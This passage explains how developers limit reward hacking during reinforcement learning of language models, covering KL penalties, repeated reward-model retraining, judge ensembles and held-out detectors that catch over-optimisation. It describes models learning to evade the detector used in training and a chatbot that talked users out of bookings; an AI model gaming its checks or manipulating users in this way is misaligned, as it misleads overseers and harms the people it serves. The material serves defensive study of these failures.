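Developers can limit how far optimisation goes, for instance by penalising KL divergence from the original model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had about the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the model closer to the original but didn't improve the true score at a given distance from it. To stop near the peak of the true score, developers still need some way to measure it, because the proxy score doesn't show when the true score starts to fall. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often leave some of a model's potential unused, and El and Zou cite a study in which a KL penalty reduced harmful behaviour but made the model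 perform worse.

Another option is to retrain the reward model during optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the true score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

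Ensembles combine several judges. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of manipulative texts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and one flag is enough to reject a text, together they miss only 0.8% of manipulative texts but wrongly flag 14% of harmless ones. If the judges learned from the same labels, however, they may all miss the same manipulative texts, and training can push a model towards producing them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited in *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026), concluded in their title that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

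Developers can check a trained model with a held-out detector, one not used in training, just as a platform can audit its feed with a second classifier. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimised score and a held-out model's score as a measure of over-optimisation. Suppose two detectors each flag 10% of a model's texts before training. If the detector used in training flags 2% afterwards and the held-out one flags 9%, the model has mostly learned to avoid being flagged by the first detector. If both fall to 2%, the improvement is more likely to be real.

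The held-out detector needs different instructions as well as different labels. Two detectors instructed only to judge whether a reply is harmful could both have missed the chatbot that talked people out of their bookings.
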